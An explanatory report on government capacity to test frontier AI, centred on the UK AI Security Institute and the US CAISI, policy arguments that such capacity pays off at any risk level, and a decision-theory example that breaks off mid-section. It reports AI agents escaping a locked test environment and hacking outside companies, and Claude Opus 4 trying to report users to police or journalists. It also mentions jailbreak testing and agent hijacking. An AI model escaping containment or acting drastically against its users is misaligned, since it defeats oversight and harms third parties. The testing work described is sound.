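# Government technical capacity for testing frontier AI, and the case that it pays off at any level of risk

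## What is state technical capacity for AI, and which government bodies have it?

State technical capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's own ability to test and understand AI models, especially the most advanced ones. It consists of skilled staff, computing power, access to the models, and a channel to the people who make decisions. Most discussion of it centres on two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both employ researchers who examine the leading companies' models, in some cases before public release, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. People who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI often agree that governments should have this ability, because they think it is worthwhile whether the danger proves large or small. Others doubt this reasoning, or doubt that governments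 can put it into practice.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, whereas older systems did a single job. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how fast the frontier moves. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people five minutes on average. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take them two hours and 17 minutes, and newer models have since surpassed it. Lawmakers need a more fixed definition, and California adopted one in 2025 based on the amount of computation used to train a model.

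An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. A tester may give the model several hundred programming problems and count the solutions, or may spend a week trying to get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which houses CAISI, describes both kinds of test. CAISI scores models automatically on software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It has also built a mock office suite with realistic files, where testers check whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by reading and answering email.

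### The four parts, and what fails without them

Suppose a developer tells a government it will release a new model in three weeks, and a minister wants to know whether the model would help an amateur criminal break into hospital networks.

Officials without skilled colleagues can run an off-the-shelf test, but they cannot tell whether a low score means a weak model or a badly run test, because models often do much better once an expert gives them suitable tools and instructions. Computing power matters because in a serious test the model attempts many tasks, many times each, and some attempts run for hours. An agency short of computing power can finish only a few attempts in the time it has. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, the agency also has to supply the computers.

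Without access before release, an agency gets a model on the same day as criminals do. The level of access matters too, because the public version refuses many hacking requests. A tester who has only that version mostly measures the refusals and learns little about the underlying ability, which is what matters once somebody finds a way to get around them. Companies' terms of service may forbid testers from looking for one. For this reason, CAISI's agreements with frontier developers, as NIST describes them, provide privileged access before and after release and waive those terms, so that staff can try to "jailbreak" a model (trick it into bypassing its safeguards).

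Suppose the testers do everything right and find that the model does help. If their report goes to an official with no say over hospitals, nobody strengthens the hospital networks before the release date. In Britain, testers' views reached the top of government in late November 2026, when UK AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and he read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On the same day, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is harder to judge how much the letter influenced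 him, since he had also spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers.

The American channel for passing on test findings has been weaker. A White House official said a plan to move three senior CAISI officials closer to the president's staff was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. The problem was how findings were passed on, which more testers or chips would not have fixed.

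### Why companies hold most of the knowledge

Governments led the development of some earlier strategic technologies. American nuclear weapons came out of a government laboratory at Los Alamos, and the internet grew out of research that the Defense Department funded. But private companies have done most of the building in AI since the rise of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. Egan and colleagues cite an expectation that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would invest as much as $320 billion in AI development and infrastructure in 2025. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, CAISI receives $10 million a year, which is 1/32,000 of $320 billion.

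That comparison overstates the problem in one respect. Much of the $320 billion pays for data centres that serve customers, and a government can test a model without building one, just as a crash-test laboratory costs far less than a car industry. But the ratio still matters when a public body competes for researchers and computing power. According to the same think-tank report, the United States houses about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and the private sector owns almost 94 percent of that share.

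Developers' advantage over governments comes as much from their position as from their money. A developer trains the model, works with it before any outsider sees it, and largely decides what to tell the public. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google agreed to report publicly on what its systems could do and on how outside groups, including governments, had taken part in assessing the risks. About a year later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, publishing a brief summary three weeks after the launch and a fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the launch. Egan and colleagues cite this as a sign that voluntary promises weaken under competition. One case proves little about the whole industry, but it does show that the developer controls when safety information comes out.

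The companies can measure how fluently a model discusses nuclear physics, but they are badly placed to judge which of its answers would help somebody build a bomb, because much of the knowledge needed is secret and belongs to the state. Since early 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to assess its models for this risk. Egan and colleagues call AI risk "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the mandate to protect national security while the firms have the technical expertise. A government that only reads the companies' reports cannot check them, and it leaves its own specialist knowledge unused. The definition therefore requires a government to have its *own* ability, although outside groups can supply part of it. CAISI, for instance, has agreements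 with research organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, some of which give it private test sets.

### Understanding, regulating and using AI

The term "AI policy" tends to blur the differences between understanding a technology, regulating it and using it, which are easier to see with cars. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tries to understand cars by driving them into walls with dummies inside and analysing the results. It regulates them by prescribing safety standards. A government department uses cars when it buys a fleet for its staff. The Associated Press story on CAISI compares AI testing with crash tests to point out how different the two look.

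Regulating AI means placing legal duties on those who make or sell it, and a government can do so without testing anything. Under California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, companies that develop frontier models must publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's emergency services and protect whistleblowers. The state can enforce these duties from documents alone. Egan and colleagues argue that the European Union, whose AI Act is the best-known law in the field, regulates heavily but lacks the capacity to understand and test the risks. Their evidence is that Europe has a shrinking number of competitive AI firms and is losing researchers to better-paid American jobs. This is only indirect evidence about whether officials in Brussels can evaluate a model, since an agency could in principle hire good testers in a region with few developers. Britain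 has far fewer large AI firms than the United States but a bigger government institute for testing AI.

Using AI inside government is a separate skill from testing it. Within NIST, CAISI tests frontier models, while a separate programme, Enterprise AI, gives NIST's own staff meeting transcription, coding assistants and customer-support chatbots, and trains them to use these tools. Governments can spend much more on using AI than on testing it. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded leading AI companies $200 million contracts, each worth twenty times what CAISI receives in a year. Even heavy use of AI does not give officials the understanding needed to test it, because an official who works with a chatbot all day does not learn what it could do for a hacker.

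These activities sometimes overlap. NIST has announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, to support evaluation of AI at the procurement stage. The testers' knowledge can then inform the government's purchases, and it could also inform regulation if a legislature chose to write some. But a state can understand frontier models without regulating them, and this is broadly the position of Britain and the United States.

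Technical capacity is only one part of preparedness. Egan and colleagues list something close to it, which they call "situational awareness", alongside the abilities to change policy quickly and to contain the damage when an incident happens. A government could be excellent at testing and poor at the other two.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. An institute profile that predates its present directors lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. The institute also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Companies give it their models before release for pre-deployment testing. It is connected to the rest of government partly through people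 who hold two posts. Jade Leung, its vice-chair, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The institute does research and gives advice. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release, and it depends on the companies' cooperation for access. Although Prime Minister Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" in November 2026, he only asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

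### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which, as NIST (2025) explained to staff and advisers, would stay inside the agency. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). On paper, the latest change seems to have affected only the wording. In 2025 NIST described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems, and NIST's *Center for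 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the sentence with "SI" for "AI". "CAISI" here refers to the center in all three periods.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The evaluations it leads are unclassified, and part of the American government's technical capacity is in its nuclear, intelligence and defence agencies. CAISI chairs a taskforce that includes several of these agencies, so its own budget understates what the government as a whole can do, though by how much is not public.

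Like UK AISI, CAISI cannot approve or forbid a release, but the American position became less clear during 2026. In June, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this request as a sharp change of course. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House settled the detailed testing framework in August but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

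Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That is too strong as a legal description, because companies are free to refuse the government's requests. It may be accurate in practice, since a company that wants federal contracts and goodwill could find it awkward to refuse. Outsiders could not settle the point because the text was unpublished. Conner also lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI because so many of the models it wants to see before release are American.

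### Other countries

UK AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada are among the countries that now have similar institutes, mostly younger and smaller. Several of these bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI. UK AISI and CAISI also have their own agreement and have tested models together.

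## Who argues that government expertise pays off at any level of risk, and on what grounds?

Two teams of writers who expect very different futures for AI agree that governments "must build capacity to track and understand developments in the AI industry". Thomas Larsen and his co-writers wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass human abilities. Sayash Kapoor and his co-writer wrote an essay that compares AI with electricity. In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and others attended a two-day workshop for people with opposed views of AI, hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. That November the two teams published this and other shared positions in the magazine Asterisk, as *Common Ground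 between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

Some supporters of government expertise in AI call it a no-regret policy, meaning one that helps, or at least does no harm, however AI turns out. Think tanks, legal scholars and AI companies have made versions of this case, for different reasons and with different agencies in mind.

### Robustness when nobody can calculate the odds

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades, because hospitals, courts and firms change their routines slowly even when models improve quickly. They worry mainly about what people will do with AI, from terrorism and cyberattacks to mass surveillance and rising inequality. They call the danger of an AI system escaping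 human control "speculative".

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers face a dilemma, because a defence against one danger can worsen another. Letting only a few licensed companies build powerful models may help contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), but it also gives those companies more power and leaves many products dependent on the same model, with the same flaws. Encouraging open-weight models has the opposite effects. They doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

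One common way to settle such a conflict is to estimate probabilities. If a disaster has the value U, a large negative number, and a 10 percent chance of happening, the analyst counts it as 0.1 × U. The analyst adds up the costs and benefits of each policy in this way and picks the policy with the best total. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate their odds from the known contents of the deck, but an AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no exact model. Published probabilities are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

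Analysts do not know whether some policies would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting access to models might raise it. They also argue, on political principle, that a licensing rule limits people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject, while paying for defences does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose to prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their "no regret" list contains three groups of measures that pass this test. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. Another builds the means for good policy: more research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, international cooperation, public AI literacy and "increasing technical expertise in government". The third includes early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection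 for whistleblowers. They leave some of their own favourite ideas off the list, including the promotion of open models, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing such ideas cautiously, but leaving them off makes the list more credible because it doesn't simply repeat their existing preferences.

Government expertise is one item on that list, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how much of it a state needs. Their other arguments suggest an agency unlike UK AISI or CAISI. They complain that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities while almost nobody studies how criminals use AI. They also distrust test scores as a guide to real effects, citing a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. An agency built on this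 advice would spend much of its time on incidents and on systems already in use. But in the joint essay they accept a government role in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake.

### Early warning of a runaway in AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, wants government expertise because it expects little time to react. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. In the joint essay, three of the group's members gave their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can do, only faster and more cheaply. Daniel Kokotajlo said 2030, Larsen 2033 and Eli Lifland 2035. The group expects most methods of controlling AI to fail as the systems become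 superhuman.

Both teams agree in that essay that rapid gains made in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for them. Tests before public release would not be enough, because a company could use a powerful unreleased model for months to speed up its research. Officials would therefore need to see what happens inside the companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor want the same information for their own reason. They doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think the pace of progress depends on the world outside the laboratory. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why a middle ground between the two outlooks is hard to find. Good measurements could at least show which outlook fits events better, and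 the two teams are working together on metrics for that.

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were publicly worried about the same loop. Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, and had called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

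The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will race "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*. In a passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they argue that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor model releases, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

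The employees have a much more ambitious purpose than Narayanan and Kapoor. They want governments to be able to restrain the whole industry if necessary, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Five criteria for a low-regret measure

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy, answered the employees' statement in August 2026. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their co-authors accept that progress towards automated AI research has evidence behind it, but they are unsure how much it will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. They are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm either. They also fear that a political backlash could produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Fist, Khan and colleagues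 (2026), in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore look for preparations that would cost little if the worries proved unfounded. They say that any measure should meet five criteria:

1. It targets only those AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
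4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not set up a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a small set of companies.

Three of the 23 recommendations concern state capacity. Congress would give CAISI several times its present budget and a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. CAISI could also place staff inside AI companies, organise outside evaluators, pay companies for safety and security work, and advise on export controls. The White House would assign each agency's role, with CAISI coordinating and other agencies handling their own fields, such as the Treasury for financial risks. Intelligence agencies would collect more information on Chinese AI developers and do more to protect American ones from spies.

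Hiring more testers easily meets most of the criteria. It restricts nobody, so it cannot slow the spread of AI. It would be useful even if automated AI research never arrived, because the same people could test whether models help hackers or people trying to make biological weapons. Clarifying the agencies' roles costs almost nothing. Better intelligence on Chinese developers would clearly be useful to any administration, although more spying may be hard to reconcile with the agreements on AI risk that Fist and colleagues hope the United States could one day reach with China.

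Placing officials inside companies is harder to reconcile with the list. They would learn about major research projects and company culture as well as dangerous work, so the placements would be less narrowly targeted than the first criterion requires. The rule about cautious companies is a bigger obstacle while cooperation remains voluntary, because a company that lets officials in may suffer for it. Egan and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 disclosure that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to report serious wrongdoing by users to the police or journalists. The company drew criticism, and later tests showed that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation.

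Payments from CAISI could offset this disadvantage. Fist and colleagues suggest, for instance, subsidising computing power for teams that work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). But the money would go to a few large developers, and Fist and colleagues warn in their fifth criterion against favouring a small set of companies.

CAISI already exists and cannot block a release, but under another of the 23 recommendations it would write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a company's AI crossed one, officials would consider whether to move researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. An agency that measures the risk, sets the threshold, advises the White House and pays the companies would hold considerable power even without a formal veto. The staff and access proposals meet the five criteria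 better separately than as a package.

### National security and the fear of backlash

Egan and colleagues, at the Center for a New American Security, recommend similar institutions without basing their case on runaway AI research. They worry about an attack or accident involving AI, and about how a frightened public and Congress might respond. They cite nuclear power as a warning. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, although nobody died at Three Mile Island. They extrapolate that a world running entirely on nuclear power in 2024 would have had about 5,300 deaths from accidents and pollution, compared with 4.4 million if it had run on coal.

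Situational awareness is the ability in their plan closest to state technical capacity. It supports both quick policy changes and incident response, because officials can use test results to decide which rules to change and which emergencies to rehearse. They can also learn from a real incident what the testers missed.

Much of the benefit is extra time to prepare. Once a frontier model can do something, cheaper, foreign or open-weight models can usually do it soon afterwards, so testing the best model shows the capabilities many more people will soon have. The response often involves work outside AI, such as improving power grid defences or stockpiling more medicine (Egan and colleagues discuss biodefence in general), and this takes time to organise.

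Forecasts of AI capabilities are a poor substitute for measuring them. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in an advanced virology laboratory. Most expert virologists in a survey predicted that no AI model would outperform a top team on it until after 2030, but by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had matched top-tier virologists. This is good evidence for measuring capabilities, but not for having government in particular do it, since researchers outside government built the test.

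The nuclear comparison supports only part of the argument. The containment at Three Mile Island worked as designed, and the public turned against nuclear power anyway. Technical competence may therefore do little to prevent a backlash. It could still help officials explain what happened and write a narrower rule than they otherwise would.

For Egan and colleagues, government expertise is partly a way to avoid regulation and partly a preparation for it. They want to avoid heavy regulation based on speculation, and they praise the Trump administration's emphasis on innovation. But they also want the White House and CAISI to plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case the voluntary system fails.

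### Keeping choices open

Lawyers have developed the preparatory side furthest. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, which announced their essay in LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while quickly building the ability to regulate it well. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, rest the case on four assumptions:

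- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
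- Building competent institutions takes years, so a government that waits until the technology exists will be too late.

They defend oversight with an analogy to nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone believes that private citizens should be free to buy warheads, even though many people think governments overregulated nuclear power stations. If AI becomes militarily important enough, governments will intervene, and the practical question is whether they will have the expertise to do it well.

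Detailed rules written early do not solve this problem, because the technology keeps changing. Winter and Bullock's best example is Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A regulator with skilled staff could have updated such a threshold much faster than a legislature. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that government capacity would also help regulators cope if many more firms began to build advanced AI or if progress became harder to predict, and that regulators cannot audit the companies without their own evaluations.

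Winter and Bullock would have governments hire more top experts than current duties require, as a reserve for an emergency. They also set almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital governments should put into such preparation. Even if a given sum had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, they argue, a 5 percent chance of improving how the most important invention in history arrives would justify the cost many times over.

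Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning because it multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous stake. It also does not cover every level of risk. Winter and Bullock admit that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled and transformative AI were clearly not coming. Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument in the newsletter AI Frontiers, does not try to persuade readers who are certain that advanced AI is hype. The argument is for inexpensive precautions against a future that one considers possible.

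Within that limit, the argument is meant to appeal to opposite camps. Someone who wants strict rules immediately should prefer prepared institutions to none, especially since sweeping bans have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock concedes that a libertarian may expect officials with such institutions to look for reasons to use them, but suggests that if public demand for regulation suddenly surged, companies would also benefit from a government able to respond in a targeted way.

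### Faster releases and a single national rulebook

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar affiliated with the free-market Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute, argues in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026) that people who want AI to spread quickly have a reason to support government testing even without a surge in public demand. In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld general access to models with strong hacking abilities, because many hospitals, banks and other essential services could not have defended themselves. An agency that can tell such models from harmless ones allows the harmless ones to be released sooner. Frazier wants Congress to pay for that skill, and says only Congress can make vetting compulsory. He also wants any such law to expire or come up for review after a set time, because testing methods and risks change.

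OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026). It wants Congress to make the center permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computing systems. Under the proposal, once CAISI has enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

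OpenAI would gain from this arrangement. It would keep the final decision on its products. Federal law would replace state laws on the same frontier risks, so the company would face one set of rules. Federal agencies would stop using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour developers that already work with government testers.

The proposal would also place obligations on OpenAI, including yearly independent audits, published evaluation findings, and compulsory reports of serious incidents, and it would give no blanket protection from liability. A company that wanted only a favorable label would have asked for less. However, the evaluations would become compulsory only when CAISI was ready, while Congress could override state laws as soon as it passed the rest of the federal framework. Winter and Bullock accept federal override when national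 rules replace the state ones. OpenAI's plan has that form, but how much it replaced in the early years would depend on how quickly CAISI grew.

### The same finding in different hands

If CAISI found that a new model could do most of an AI researcher's job, these groups would want different responses, judging by their stated positions. Narayanan and Kapoor would want the evidence published and would ask what the model achieved outside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project would treat the result as a warning. Fist and colleagues would compare it with a threshold agreed beforehand and consider shifting effort towards safety. Egan and colleagues would have officials strengthen defences against whatever else the model could do. Winter and Bullock would want elected politicians to decide whether it was time to regulate. OpenAI would publish the finding, explain its response, and decide for itself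 whether to release the model. All of them can support CAISI's next budget, but they would disagree about a law that dictated what CAISI did with the result.

| Camp | What it fears | What it wants the expertise for | What it would not want it to become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse of AI by people, inequality, and power in few hands | Better evidence and a society that can absorb shocks | A basis for licensing or for banning open-weight models |
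| AI Futures Project | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Early warning, including of secret progress inside companies | A check on released models only |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | A race that no company or country can leave alone | Tools for a coordinated slowdown, if one is needed | A brake on one company or country while others race on |
| Fist and colleagues | Rapid automation of AI research, and a crude political reaction to AI | Knowing when to shift effort from risky research to safety and wider use | A regulatory apparatus that is easy to misuse |
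| Egan and colleagues | Attacks, accidents and a public backlash that ends American leadership | Time to prepare defences and write targeted rules | A source of heavy regulation based on speculation |
| Winter and Bullock | An unprepared government that regulates badly in a crisis | The ability to choose well later | A route to premature rules or abuse of emergency powers |
| Frazier | Attacks on weakly defended services, and lasting barriers to useful AI | Quick release of models that prove safe | A permanent vetting system, or one created by presidential order |
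| OpenAI | Severe misuse, loss of control, and conflicting state rules | Trusted evaluations under one national framework | A gatekeeper that can block or delay releases |

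## Does the argument hold at every level of risk?

People who call government expertise in AI a no-regret policy tend to make three claims. They say it is cheap, so a country loses little if AI turns out to be fairly safe. They say it takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of danger will have nobody ready. And they say it brings benefits even if severe danger never comes. These claims rest on different facts, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

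### Cheap, slow to build and useful anyway

The Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 that an American center would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. A center that could do everything the Trump administration assigns to CAISI in its AI Action Plan would need $84 million, about the price of one F-35A fighter jet. CAISI had roughly $15 million to spend that year, made up of its own $10 million and a loan from a federal technology fund.

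The estimate may be low because it assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which seems unlikely given how fast models improve. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year. That is still a small sum for a national government, but a low cost only limits how much is wasted if the office achieves nothing. The case for the spending also depends on the office producing some benefit.

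Winter and Bullock put the most weight on the claim about time. They say it is slow to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible, lawful powers. People also misjudge fast growth. The International Energy Agency, for example, kept predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. Fist and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, if an agency took two years to build, models could complete tasks about 11 times as long when it opened as when it began hiring.

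*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also argues for preparing early, drawing on fields such as climate policy and financial regulation. AI regulators will continue to be short of information, so they need the capacity and resources to act early and scale up their response.

This argument works only if the need arises after the agency is ready. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to fully automated AI research by 2028. If they are right, an agency begun in late 2026 might be ready just in time or too late. If severe danger never comes, the government will have prepared early for nothing.

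The best recent evidence comes from spring 2026. The federal government had over a year's warning that models were close to carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached that point, according to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. Officials were unprepared, but CAISI already existed, and part of the problem was again access and coordination rather than a shortage of testers.

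The claim about everyday benefits holds only if the same staff can do work that is worth the money even without severe danger, and that it makes sense for the government to provide. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the AI Action Plan, thinks many measures against catastrophe also make AI products more reliable and reduce harms that people already suffer, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of their 2025 interview. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the RAND research organisation, expects damaging AI accidents to become common, most of them far short of a national catastrophe. He argues that the ability to withstand and manage them protects profits in mild futures and could decide a country's survival in bad ones. A measure can therefore help in every future but help much more in some than in others.

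### What information is worth

Supporters also assume that knowing more about AI must help a government decide what to do about it. Decision analysts can check this by calculating the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the usual measure as an expected benefit in money, and an alternative as the most a person should pay for the information.

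*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) restates a standard theorem that extra information cannot lower the best result an ideal decision-maker can achieve, because they can always ignore it. The information may still be worth less than it costs, and it is worth nothing if the decision-maker would make the same choice whatever they learned.

Health economists make this calculation before they recommend new research. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* assessed tests for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Removing all uncertainty about one test would have been worth about £66 million over ten years, but better data on patients' quality of life would have been worth £0 because they would not have changed the recommendation.

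Barrett's *Value of GCR Information* (2017) applied the same idea to research on global catastrophic risks, using objects from space that might hit the Earth as the example. Astronomers can count such objects and study past impacts, but a calculation about AI has to start from assumptions.

### A worked example

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A simple model can represent both errors.

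Suppose a government must choose between light and strict rules for frontier AI, and thinks that severe risk is real with probability p. The costs below, in billions of dollars, are invented to illustrate the method.

| | Severe risk is real | Severe risk is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 0 |
| Strict rules | 20 | 10 |

The expected loss is 100p under light rules and 20p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 10p, under strict rules. The two are equal when 90p = 10, so p = 1/9, or about 11 percent. A government with no further information should choose light rules below that point and strict rules above it.

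Now suppose that a perfect test reveals the truth before the government chooses. It will pick strict rules only if the risk is real, and pay 20. Otherwise it will pick light rules and pay nothing. Its expected cost falls to 20p, so the value of perfect information is:

min(100p, 10 + 10p) − 20p

At p = 1 percent, the government would choose light rules without the test, at an expected cost of 1. The perfect test cuts this to 0.2, a gain of 0.8. At 10 percent, the test cuts the cost from 10 to 2, a gain of 8. At 50 percent, the government would choose strict rules without the test, and the test cuts the cost from 15 to 10, a gain of 5.

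The gain is largest at p = 1/9, where the government has no preference between the two kinds of rules. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, reports the same pattern for a related class of two-option decisions. Greater uncertainty therefore does not always make information more valuable. A government at 50 percent is as unsure as it can be, but it gains less from learning the truth than a government at 10 percent, because it already strongly favours strict rules.

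The $84 million budget is 0.084 on this scale. The formula reduces to 80p when p is below 1/9 and to 10(1 − p) when p is above it, so the result is more than 0.084 for any p between about 0.1 and 99 percent. If tests were perfect, almost everyone should therefore want to pay for them.

### What changes when the test can be wrong

Suppose instead that the test misses one real danger in ten and raises a false alarm in one safe case in ten.

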